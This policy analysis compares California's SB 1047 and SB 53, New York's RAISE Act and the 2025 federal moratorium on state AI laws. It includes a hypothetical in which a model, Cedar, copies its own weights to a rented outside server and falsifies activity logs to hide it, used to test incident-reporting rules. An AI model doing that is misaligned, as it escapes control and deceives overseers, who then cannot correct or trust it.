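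The act does not specify how safe a model must be or what the framework must promise. If Cedar's developer writes that it will test each model for a week before release, the state can penalise it for testing for only three days, but if it writes that it will test "as appropriate", the state has very little to enforce. Any law that holds companies to promises they write themselves has this weakness, because a careful lawyer would advise the vaguer wording. Publicity gives companies some reason to be specific, because journalists and rival companies can see a vague framework.

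SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can face it. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of about $17 million for Cedar, but usually only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can act on a missing report even if nobody was hurt. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so.

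### What lawmakers took out

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, some whistleblower protection and the plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. It dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability, signed statements of compliance and checks on customers of large computing clusters, as well as the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If the University of California hosts CalCompute, SB 53 lets it accept private donations, which FLI had wanted to limit in 2024.

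The Legislature weakened SB 53 further in early September 2025, a few days before the final votes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. An outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw in Cedar therefore has no protection under the act, though SB 1047 would have provided it. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams if they report a violation of the law, but not if they report a danger that is legal.

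The most important loss was the independent audit. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it again. They wanted 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty, and called a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" excessive. The $1 million is the maximum, though, and the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation.

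They also argued that the revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had warned against tests based on developer size for the same reason. But the example does not fit well, since DeepSeek's V3 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and the act would not have covered it even without a revenue test.

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. It accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). As with SB 1047, opposition in the Senate grew while the bill became milder.

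### FLI's statement of 3 October

Four days after Newsom signed SB 53, Kleinman applauded him and called the law "a landmark moment". He conceded that "more work remains" but did not say what. He may have meant licensing, independent audits and new liability rules, which FLI had asked Congress for in June 2024 and which SB 53 does not include.

Kleinman went too far when he said lawmakers had begun to establish "the same safeguards that exist for every other industry", and named drugs, aircraft and sandwich shops. Drug companies and aircraft makers need approval for their products, as Tegmark had reminded senators in 2023, and a health inspector can close a sandwich shop. Cedar's developer needs no approval from California, and SB 53 provides for no inspectors. The praise may have been good tactics, since legislators who took a political risk on SB 53 would be less willing to take another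 if its supporters called it weak.

### New York's RAISE Act

At the same time, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored a similar bill in New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March 2025. That first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a yearly independent audit and protection for employees and contractors who report dangers. The version the legislature passed in June included neither.

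The June version, New York Senate print 6953-B, was still stricter than SB 53. Before using or releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not use or release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order compliance.

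The June version also covered some smaller models. Developers can train a small model on a large one's output to give it many of the same abilities, which is called *distillation*. The bill applied to models that a large developer distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which partly addressed Newsom's objection about small models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025) describes New York's unusual procedure for this, in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the changes she wants. No formal rule requires the legislature to pass the second bill, but it always has. Hochul said she wanted the changes because the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity",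 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53.

She signed the second bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It repeals the June text and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the rule on distilled models, and the court orders. It also lowers the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

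In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors stressed what RAISE adds to California's law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the maximum fine for repeat violations is three times as high. The sponsors did not mention that this maximum is a tenth of the one the legislature approved in June.

Their strongest claim is about the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and require further reports. Large developers pay its costs and may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their owners and contacts. This resembles licensing, but the law doesn't let the office refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. A company that ignores the filing rule faces a fine of $1,000 a day in addition to the fees it owes.

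FLI's role in New York is less clear than its role in California. FLI reported the signing in its review of 2025, but that does not show it worked for the law, and the sponsors' announcement does not credit any outside group.

### One incident under each law

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and some distilled models | Over 10²⁶ operations |
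| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training such models | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Prior approval | None, but no release at an unreasonable risk | None | None, but no release at an unreasonable risk | None, but developers must file a statement |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
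| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose Cedar's developer works in both states and uses Cedar to manage its own computer systems. On Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer discovers that Cedar has copied its weights to a rented server outside the company and made false entries in the activity log to hide the transfer. Nobody is hurt, and the company deletes the copy. Its safety team concludes from the event that the risk of catastrophe is higher than it had assumed.

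Under SB 1047, the escape of the weights would have been a safety incident in itself, and the company would have had until Thursday 4 March to report it to the Attorney General. If the company had missed the deadline, the Attorney General probably could not have collected the main penalty, because the delay hurt nobody. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to comply. The next yearly audit would have checked whether the company had followed its protocol.

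The June version of RAISE would have treated the escape the same way, requiring the company to report it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division by 4 March. A late report could have cost the company up to $10 million. The company would also have had to stop using Cedar, even in-house, if further use created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Under SB 53, by contrast, the escape of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The company must still report this event by 16 March, because Cedar used deception to defeat its monitoring and the safety team thinks the risk of catastrophe has risen. The report stays out of the public records. If Cedar had copied itself without touching the log, the company would not have had to report it, and California might never have found out.

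The final RAISE Act defines incidents as SB 53 does, so the same event without the false entries would not count in New York either. If the company made false entries, it has to report the event to the new office by 4 March. The sponsors advertised the shorter deadline, but the definition matters much more. Twelve extra days matter little for an event the company has already contained, while a narrow definition can keep regulators from learning about near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal faults before they cause deaths.

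### Are disclosure laws enough?

The case for audits is that outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its own framework, which is the main enforceable requirement of SB 53. The Attorney General would have to learn of a breach from the company's reports or from an employee willing to risk their career. An auditor with access to internal records would find some breaches that would otherwise go unreported. Newsom's experts had emphasised independent evaluation, as FLI had in 2024.

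The argument against requiring audits is partly practical. Few auditors were qualified, which is why the California bill had delayed the requirement until 2030, and a rushed audit by an inexperienced firm could give false reassurance. Anthropic argued for disclosure on different grounds in its letter to the committee. It said earlier attempts at regulation had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates", whereas SB 53 would write into law what Anthropic and several competitors already did. Without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes.

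Anthropic is right that disclosure makes quiet retreats harder, but SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework openly, as long as it publishes the change with a justification. An audit would not have prevented this, since the auditor would only have compared the company's conduct with its current protocol. A rule against unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE, would have set a minimum that the company could not rewrite. Losing the audit weakened enforcement, but losing that rule did more to limit what these laws can achieve.

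Other critics thought states should not require even disclosure. Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI regulation, called an earlier version of RAISE an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", according to Global Relay. A draft of Trump's executive order, which MultiState quoted in November 2025, described SB 53 as "complex and burdensome" and the catastrophic risks behind it as "purely speculative". Only the complaint about a patchwork is a reason to prefer a federal law, because a federal disclosure law would be just as pointless as a state one if the risks were imaginary.

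The patchwork argument is weak for these two laws because Cedar's developer can write one framework that satisfies both states and meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Even Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California "in the absence of federal action". The laws could still diverge, because New York's office can add reporting duties that California lacks. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), already described some of New York's provisions as "a marked departure".

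FLI and Anthropic both accepted that federal rules could be better. Anthropic wrote that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI would not wait for Washington. Kleinman said that states would have to keep "filling the void" until there were strong federal standards. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, and the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also overrides newer local rules on catastrophic risk, much as the industry wanted Congress to override state rules.

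SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its yearly incident reports until 2027, so the public got no official count of incidents in the law's first year. The Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether lawmakers should change the definition of a frontier model. The RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, reviving the most disputed idea.

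## How was the ten-year ban on state AI laws defeated in July 2025?

The Moratorium would probably have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable for ten years. In May 2025, while both state bills were still before their legislatures, House Republicans wrote it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget reconciliation bill that carried most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. The Senate removed it on 1 July. The main steps were these:

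- *14 May.* The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves the ban by 29 votes to 24, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove it, according to Inside Global Tech.
- *22 May.* The full House passes the bill by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP reported.
- *5 June.* Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, publishes a version that ties the ban to federal money for broadband.
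- *21 June.* The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, finds that the ban can stay in the bill.
- *26 June.* She reopens the question, and Senate Republicans narrow the text again.
- *30 June.* Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, announce a compromise that would last five years. By evening Blackburn has abandoned it.
- *1 July.* At about 4.30 a.m. the Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

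### What the House text covered

The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. FLI described this in its newsletter issue *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* as a ban on states passing their own laws. Under the text, states could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced either new or existing ones.

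The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that materially influences or replaces a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. That includes credit scoring, which banks relied on decades before the current wave of AI.

The House listed four kinds of law that states could still enforce:

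1. laws whose main purpose and effect is to help companies deploy AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits for that purpose;
2. laws that place no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes the same requirement or a general law imposes it equally on non-AI systems that do comparable work;
3. laws that charge no fee, unless the fee is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems;
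4. any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The drafters joined the first three conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all three. A general consumer protection law would have failed because nobody wrote it to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), two of the ban's leading supporters, treated the conditions in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* as separate exceptions, any one of which would save a law. A state would have had to risk a lawsuit to find out which reading was right, though a court would probably have agreed with Frazier and Thierer, since judges often presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it says so clearly.

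On Frazier and Thierer's reading, the woman who took ten times the correct dose on a pharmacy assistant's advice could still have sued for negligence, provided that the same rule applied to comparable software without AI. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, objected in *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that AI usually replaces a person, so there may be no comparable system. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, although older programs for checking doses might have been close enough in her case. The association went too far in claiming that self-driving cars could have ignored speed limits, because those limits apply in the same way to cars with ordinary cruise control.

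Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, estimated what would have happened to particular state laws. He worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the ban, but he did not claim that every law would fall:

| Law | What it does | Lead sponsor | Would the ban have voided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to disclose its use | Democrat | Likely |
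| Utah SB 149 | Requires some disclosures when consumers deal with generative AI | Republican | Likely |
| Texas HB 4 | Gives people rights over their data, including a right to opt out of automated profiling for important decisions | Republican | Possibly |
| Maine LD 1585 | Restricts officials' use of facial recognition | Democrat | Possibly |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 | Bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public | Democrat | Unlikely |

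The New Hampshire law was probably safe because a state's rules for its own agencies do not regulate interstate commerce. The Texas law was a closer case. Frazier and Thierer thought general privacy laws would survive, but Haykel pointed out that the right to opt out of profiling applies directly to automated decisions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 laws at risk, while Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force. The definitions are so broad that the total depends on what one counts as an AI law.

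### The case for a ban

Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Thierer, of the R Street Institute, were defending an idea that was partly their own. Thierer had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a report in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. They mainly argued that companies could face fifty different sets of rules. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states.

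This argument is strongest for small firms that sell in many states. For example, a twelve-person company might sell software that ranks job applications. Its customers in Illinois would have to disclose their use of AI and could not let the software use zip codes as a substitute for race. Colorado's law requires companies to keep hiring data to show that they did not discriminate. The company would also have to work out which states' definitions cover its product, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, counted 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. A large competitor would face the same legal costs but could spread them over far more sales.

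Frazier and Thierer gave a less convincing example, warning that New York's RAISE Act and a pending Illinois bill would be costly for "smaller labs and startups". The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 had a $100 million threshold for training costs, so the firm with twelve employees would have had no duties under it.

Opponents answered that state laws differ but rarely conflict. Obsolete asked supporters for two laws that a company could not obey at once. Chilson replied with his count of definitions but did not name any such laws. Companies can usually comply by following the strictest rule everywhere. This weakens the claim that compliance is impossible, but it does not resolve the complaint about cost, and it means one strict state can set the rule for the others.

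Supporters also warned about China. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that a patchwork of state laws would have "serious implications" for America's race with China, according to TechCrunch. Obsolete replied that China had narrowed the gap despite regulating AI more strictly than the United States. China's rules are national, though, so a supporter could say the problem was inconsistent regulation rather than strict regulation. Fixing that would take one national law, which the House text did not include.

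In a letter to Senate leaders on 28 May, Alliance for the Future (2025) called the ban "breathing room" in which Congress could write national standards. The House text did not require Congress to write any. The ban would also have removed a reason to do so, because companies that wanted uniformity would already have had it, with no AI-specific state rules. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, gave the example of Section 230, a national rule that Congress passed partly because courts in the 1990s had reached conflicting decisions about the liability of online platforms.

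### "Replaced with nothing"

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected that the bill proposed no federal scheme to replace the state laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who agreed that state rules could become a burden, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" for the same reason. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the ban's main advocates in the House, had himself told a technology conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

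Frazier and Thierer had two replies. The first was that Congress had preempted state law before without a federal substitute. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped them from regulating airlines' fares and routes. These precedents refute the common claim that Congress had never done so. But both laws were much narrower than the Moratorium, and the airline law left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. No federal agency had similar power over AI models.

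Their second reply was that general laws would still apply. A state could sue a company that used AI to defraud customers or discriminate against tenants, and federal agencies would keep their powers. This answers the most alarming claims about lawless companies, but it does not replace duties that apply before anyone is hurt. General consumer law does not require Cedar's developer to publish a safety framework or to report that its model copied itself to an outside server. Those were the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the ban would have most damaged the kind of law FLI wanted.

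The ban also went further than some of the industry had asked. In advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google paired preemption with a national framework, and the trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium only on laws about frontier models, lasting until national standards existed. TechNet's version would have spared the Utah and Illinois laws and attracted fewer opponents, but it would still have blocked both frontier safety bills.

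### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Under the Senate's *Byrd rule*, a provision can be struck from a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on the federal budget, or if that effect is merely incidental to a policy change. If the parliamentarian advises that a provision breaks the rule, keeping it takes 60 votes. The House ban was vulnerable because forbidding Illinois to enforce a law on hiring software, for example, does not change federal spending. House Republicans had put the ban next to $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems, but the department could have bought the computers without the ban.

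Cruz therefore attached the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet access to places that lack it. He proposed adding $500 million and asking states to suspend their AI laws in return. This gave the ban a plausible effect on the budget, because it would decide who received federal money. Senate Republicans also began to call the ban a "temporary pause", according to Regulatory Oversight.

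Accounts differ on whether the first Senate text applied only to states that took the money. *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), by Haykel and Tech Policy Press, described it as binding on those states. Alvarez later wrote that the text mentioned the money only in passing and would have bound every state, and that Cruz tied the ban more closely to the money after the parliamentarian raised concerns. The 21 June ruling surprised many people in Washington, including FLI's Jason Van Beek, who told Obsolete he had thought the ban was "so very clearly a policy proposal" that it could not survive.

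The next dispute was over how much money a state would risk. Until 26 June, the wording might have let the Commerce Department withdraw a state's share of the $42.5 billion even if the state had refused any part of the new $500 million. Under the revised text, only states that accepted some of the $500 million would risk their share of the larger fund. If Congress divided both sums equally among the fifty states, each would be offered $10 million and would risk $850 million by accepting it.

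A well-advised governor would probably have turned down that offer. Obsolete noted that poorer and more rural states would find it harder to refuse, since BEAD money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. California and New York, whose laws worried the industry most, could have kept them by rejecting a small grant. Cruz's changes to make the ban fit the Byrd rule had therefore removed most of the national uniformity that was supposed to justify it.

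Cruz had also removed the House's exception for criminal law. Alvarez thought this could have blocked Utah from enforcing a new law against AI-generated sexual images of children. The change also hurt Cruz politically, because he needed every Republican who worried about child safety.

### The five-year compromise

Blackburn's main concern was Tennessee's ELVIS Act on voice and likeness. On 18 June she joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington at a press conference. On 26 June there were reports that she had sent John Thune, the Republican leader, a letter asking him to drop the ban, also signed by Josh Hawley and Rand Paul.

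The compromise that she and Cruz announced on 30 June halved the term to five years. It exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image or voice, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that many laws meant to protect people from AI necessarily burden it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act was a response to AI imitations, so a company could have argued that nearly all of the act's burden fell on AI. Courts might have rejected that argument, especially if they read "undue" to mean unjustified, but Tennessee would still have had to go to court to defend a law that the compromise was supposed to protect.

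Public Citizen said the same day that the new text fixed nothing (*Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'*, 2025). The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, told senators that it would count their votes on removing the ban in its ratings of them. By evening Blackburn was co-sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision, along with Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

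Blackburn said the ban could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation", such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She was therefore open to preemption if a federal law came first, which is close to what Amodei had argued.

### What 99 to 1 measured

Far fewer senators had opposed the ban a week earlier than the final count suggests. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus against it, opponents needed four of the 53 Republicans. Shortly before the vote, Obsolete had identified three who had signed the letter to Thune and two more, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, who had expressed concerns. With those five and Collins, the amendment would have had 53 votes, but Cramer and Scott had not committed to supporting it. Opponents also feared that Thune would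 restore the ban through a final amendment that Republicans would support as a party.

Blackburn's change of side made defeat nearly certain, so the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend the provision and go on record against Republican governors and child-safety groups. Cruz himself voted to remove it, saying that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. He still insisted that the five-year version had Trump's support, and he blamed outside interests for its failure. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* listed China and Governor Newsom among those he blamed, and noted that he left out the Republican state officials.

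Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the larger bill, cast the only vote to keep the ban. He had announced two days earlier that he would not run for re-election, so the vote carried less electoral risk for him than for most senators.

Alvarez, who wanted the ban to fail, also concluded that the count did not reflect near-unanimous support for state AI laws. She attributed the defeat to drafting flaws and the awkward changes needed to satisfy reconciliation rules. The vote shows that almost no senator thought the provision worth defending publicly once the compromise was gone. It is weak evidence of how they would vote on a clearer ban that came with a federal standard.

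### Who opposed it

Since reconciliation let Republicans pass the bill without Democratic votes, only Republicans could force the ban out. This gave unusual influence to Republican state officials, who could object to the ban without attacking Trump's bill as a whole. Seventeen Republican governors, about two thirds of all Republican governors, wrote to Congress against it. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, accepted the industry's goal of beating China but said the country would not win by sacrificing people's health and safety. On 26 June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium* (2025) advertised a panel of Republican legislators from South Carolina, Montana, Utah and Tennessee.

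The wider coalition was bipartisan and included 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states as well as the 40 attorneys general. The NCSL (2025), which represents state legislatures, wrote to the House committee on 14 May. More than 140 organisations joined a campaign that the advocacy group Demand Progress coordinated, and its letter to senators, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), rejected both the House and Senate versions. The conservative Heritage Foundation complained that the ban removed state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones. Logos & Sofia, a working group of faith leaders, feared that technology companies would govern AI in their own interests.

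Child-safety and consumer groups also appealed to the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen and Accountable Tech gathered 25,000 petition signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. By 17 June the total had passed 60,000, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). These campaigns mostly concerned harms voters already recognised, such as deepfakes, scams and dangerous chatbots for children.

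Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. American Edge, a group funded largely by Meta, told reporters that it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the ban. The companies' money did not decide the outcome, partly because their allies in Congress had chosen a procedure that left almost no room for Republican dissent.

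### What FLI did

FLI was slow to act against the ban. Its May newsletter reported the House vote, quoted the attorneys general and cited a poll, but did not ask readers to do anything. Van Beek later admitted that he and others had been "caught off guard". He knew the Senate well, so his confidence that the Byrd rule would stop the ban was reasonable. But FLI had expected the parliamentarian to remove the ban, and opponents eventually had to defeat it themselves.

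FLI then released a video advertisement about the dangers of preemption. It appeared before the Senate removed the ban, according to FLI's newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), which gives no date, audience or cost. A video on FLI's own channels would have reached mostly its existing followers, while paid television in an undecided senator's home state could have worked as grassroots lobbying. A different organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI, ran the six-figure campaign reported in *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The campaign launched on 30 June, hours before the vote, with one spot on Fox News and Newsmax.

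Van Beek told the Washington Post that under the ban a nail salon in the capital "would have more rules to follow than the AI companies". The comparison made the absence of a federal substitute easy to grasp, because people know that a salon needs a license. Taken literally, it was an exaggeration, since AI companies would still have had to obey general laws on fraud, employment, privacy and much else. The contrast was also largely true without the ban, because no state required a license to release an AI model.

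Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, had promised to vote against any version of the bill with the ban. Van Beek told Obsolete that if she became the last obstacle in the House, she would face "unbelievable pressure" from the president and her party. The Senate vote mattered so much because if the ban had survived there, its opponents would have needed House Republicans to defeat Trump's main legislative project over one provision.

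On 30 June FLI signed a letter from more than 130 organisations, its only known action to address the compromise text in detail. The signatories argued that the burden test would undermine the exemptions, that the ELVIS Act would probably fail it, and that states with many AI laws would refuse the money, leaving the patchwork of state laws in place. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list, and FLI appeared alphabetically among the rest. The letter reached senators on the day Blackburn changed sides, but so did many other objections, and one signature among so many cannot have carried much weight by itself.

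The letter is about children, artists and consumers, and does not mention superintelligence. FLI had spent two years telling senators that advanced AI might escape human control, but in June 2025 it supported arguments that other groups had chosen. This was sensible because Blackburn cared about Tennessee's musicians and children's safety, and an argument about extinction might have made the coalition easier to dismiss. Greene talked about "skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but she was unusual among the ban's Republican critics.

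After the vote, Tegmark told TIME that the Senate's rejection of a "Big Tech power grab" underscored the "massive bipartisan opposition" to leaving AI companies unchecked. His description fits the governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers, but it is less accurate for the Senate, where many Republicans had been prepared to accept the ban until it was sure to lose. Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had written the original text, promised to keep working for preemption, according to the lawyer Fechner.

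## What happened when the ban was proposed again in late 2025?

In mid-November 2025, less than five months after the Senate removed the ban from the budget bill, House Republicans led by Majority Leader Steve Scalise began trying to put a new one into the NDAA, the annual defence bill. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had included preemption in its version. Scalise therefore needed party leaders to add it while they negotiated the final text. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), the White House adviser David Sacks was leading the effort with him, and they hoped to stop regulation in New York and California. Newsom had signed SB 53 seven weeks earlier, and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature.

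President Trump backed the ban's supporters, declaring that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 19 November someone leaked a draft executive order that would let him act against state laws without Congress. Republican leaders asked him to hold it back while they worked on the defence bill, according to a news story that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted.

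The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, also released a new estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expected from faster adoption of AI. For the estimate to be right, state laws would have to slow adoption a great deal. But Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), an essay for the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argued that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on companies that build or use AI.

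Attaching the ban to the defence bill was tempting because members who disliked the ban would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop it. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats. In the summer they could have passed the ban without any. In a letter of 20 November, which Senator Markey's office published, a group of senators wrote that Democrats had "direct control" over whether the ban became law and urged their colleagues to oppose any defence bill that contained it.

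Scalise published neither the text of the proposal nor a summary, so both sides based their arguments on guesses about what it would say. On 19 November, about 255 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter warning that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and not be held accountable. That would have been true only if the ban had no exceptions. The summer's versions had exempted general laws, and nobody outside the negotiations knew whether the new one would.

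On 2 December Scalise said Congress would leave preemption out of the bill, and the final text, published the following Sunday, did not contain it. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited a coalition that included more than 290 state lawmakers, along with parents, unions and faith leaders. Opposition within Scalise's own party must have mattered too. Josh Hawley called the measure "a terrible provision", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposed it. Scalise said only that the defence bill wasn't the best place for preemption and that Republicans were looking at others. Neither chamber voted on the measure, so there is no count of its supporters.

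### What FLI did in November

FLI reacted faster than it had in the spring, when its newsletter did not ask readers to act. The newsletter's November issue, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, asked American readers to contact their representatives and linked to a form that made this quick. This was grassroots lobbying. FLI did not say how many of its 65,000 subscribers lived in the United States or used the form. Kleinman also argued against preemption in TIME, calling a special exemption for the AI industry "nothing less than corporate welfare".

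FLI did not sign the letter of 19 November, though two partners in its deepfakes campaign, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, did. FLI's absence probably means little, because Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned hard against the defence bill provision, did not sign either. FLI's newsletter mentions no advertising against the provision. Its large advertising effort, announced in *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, came in 2026.

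The November newsletter listed "loss of control" along with job loss and discrimination among the problems that states need to be free to address. The letter that FLI signed in June had not raised the fear of uncontrollable AI.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, four days after congressional leaders published the defence bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main instruments:

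- *Lawsuits.* The Attorney General had to set up a Justice Department unit, the AI Litigation Task Force, that would do nothing except contest state AI laws in court.
- *Broadband money.* States with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" cannot receive BEAD non-deployment funds, meaning the part of their broadband grant that does not go towards building networks.

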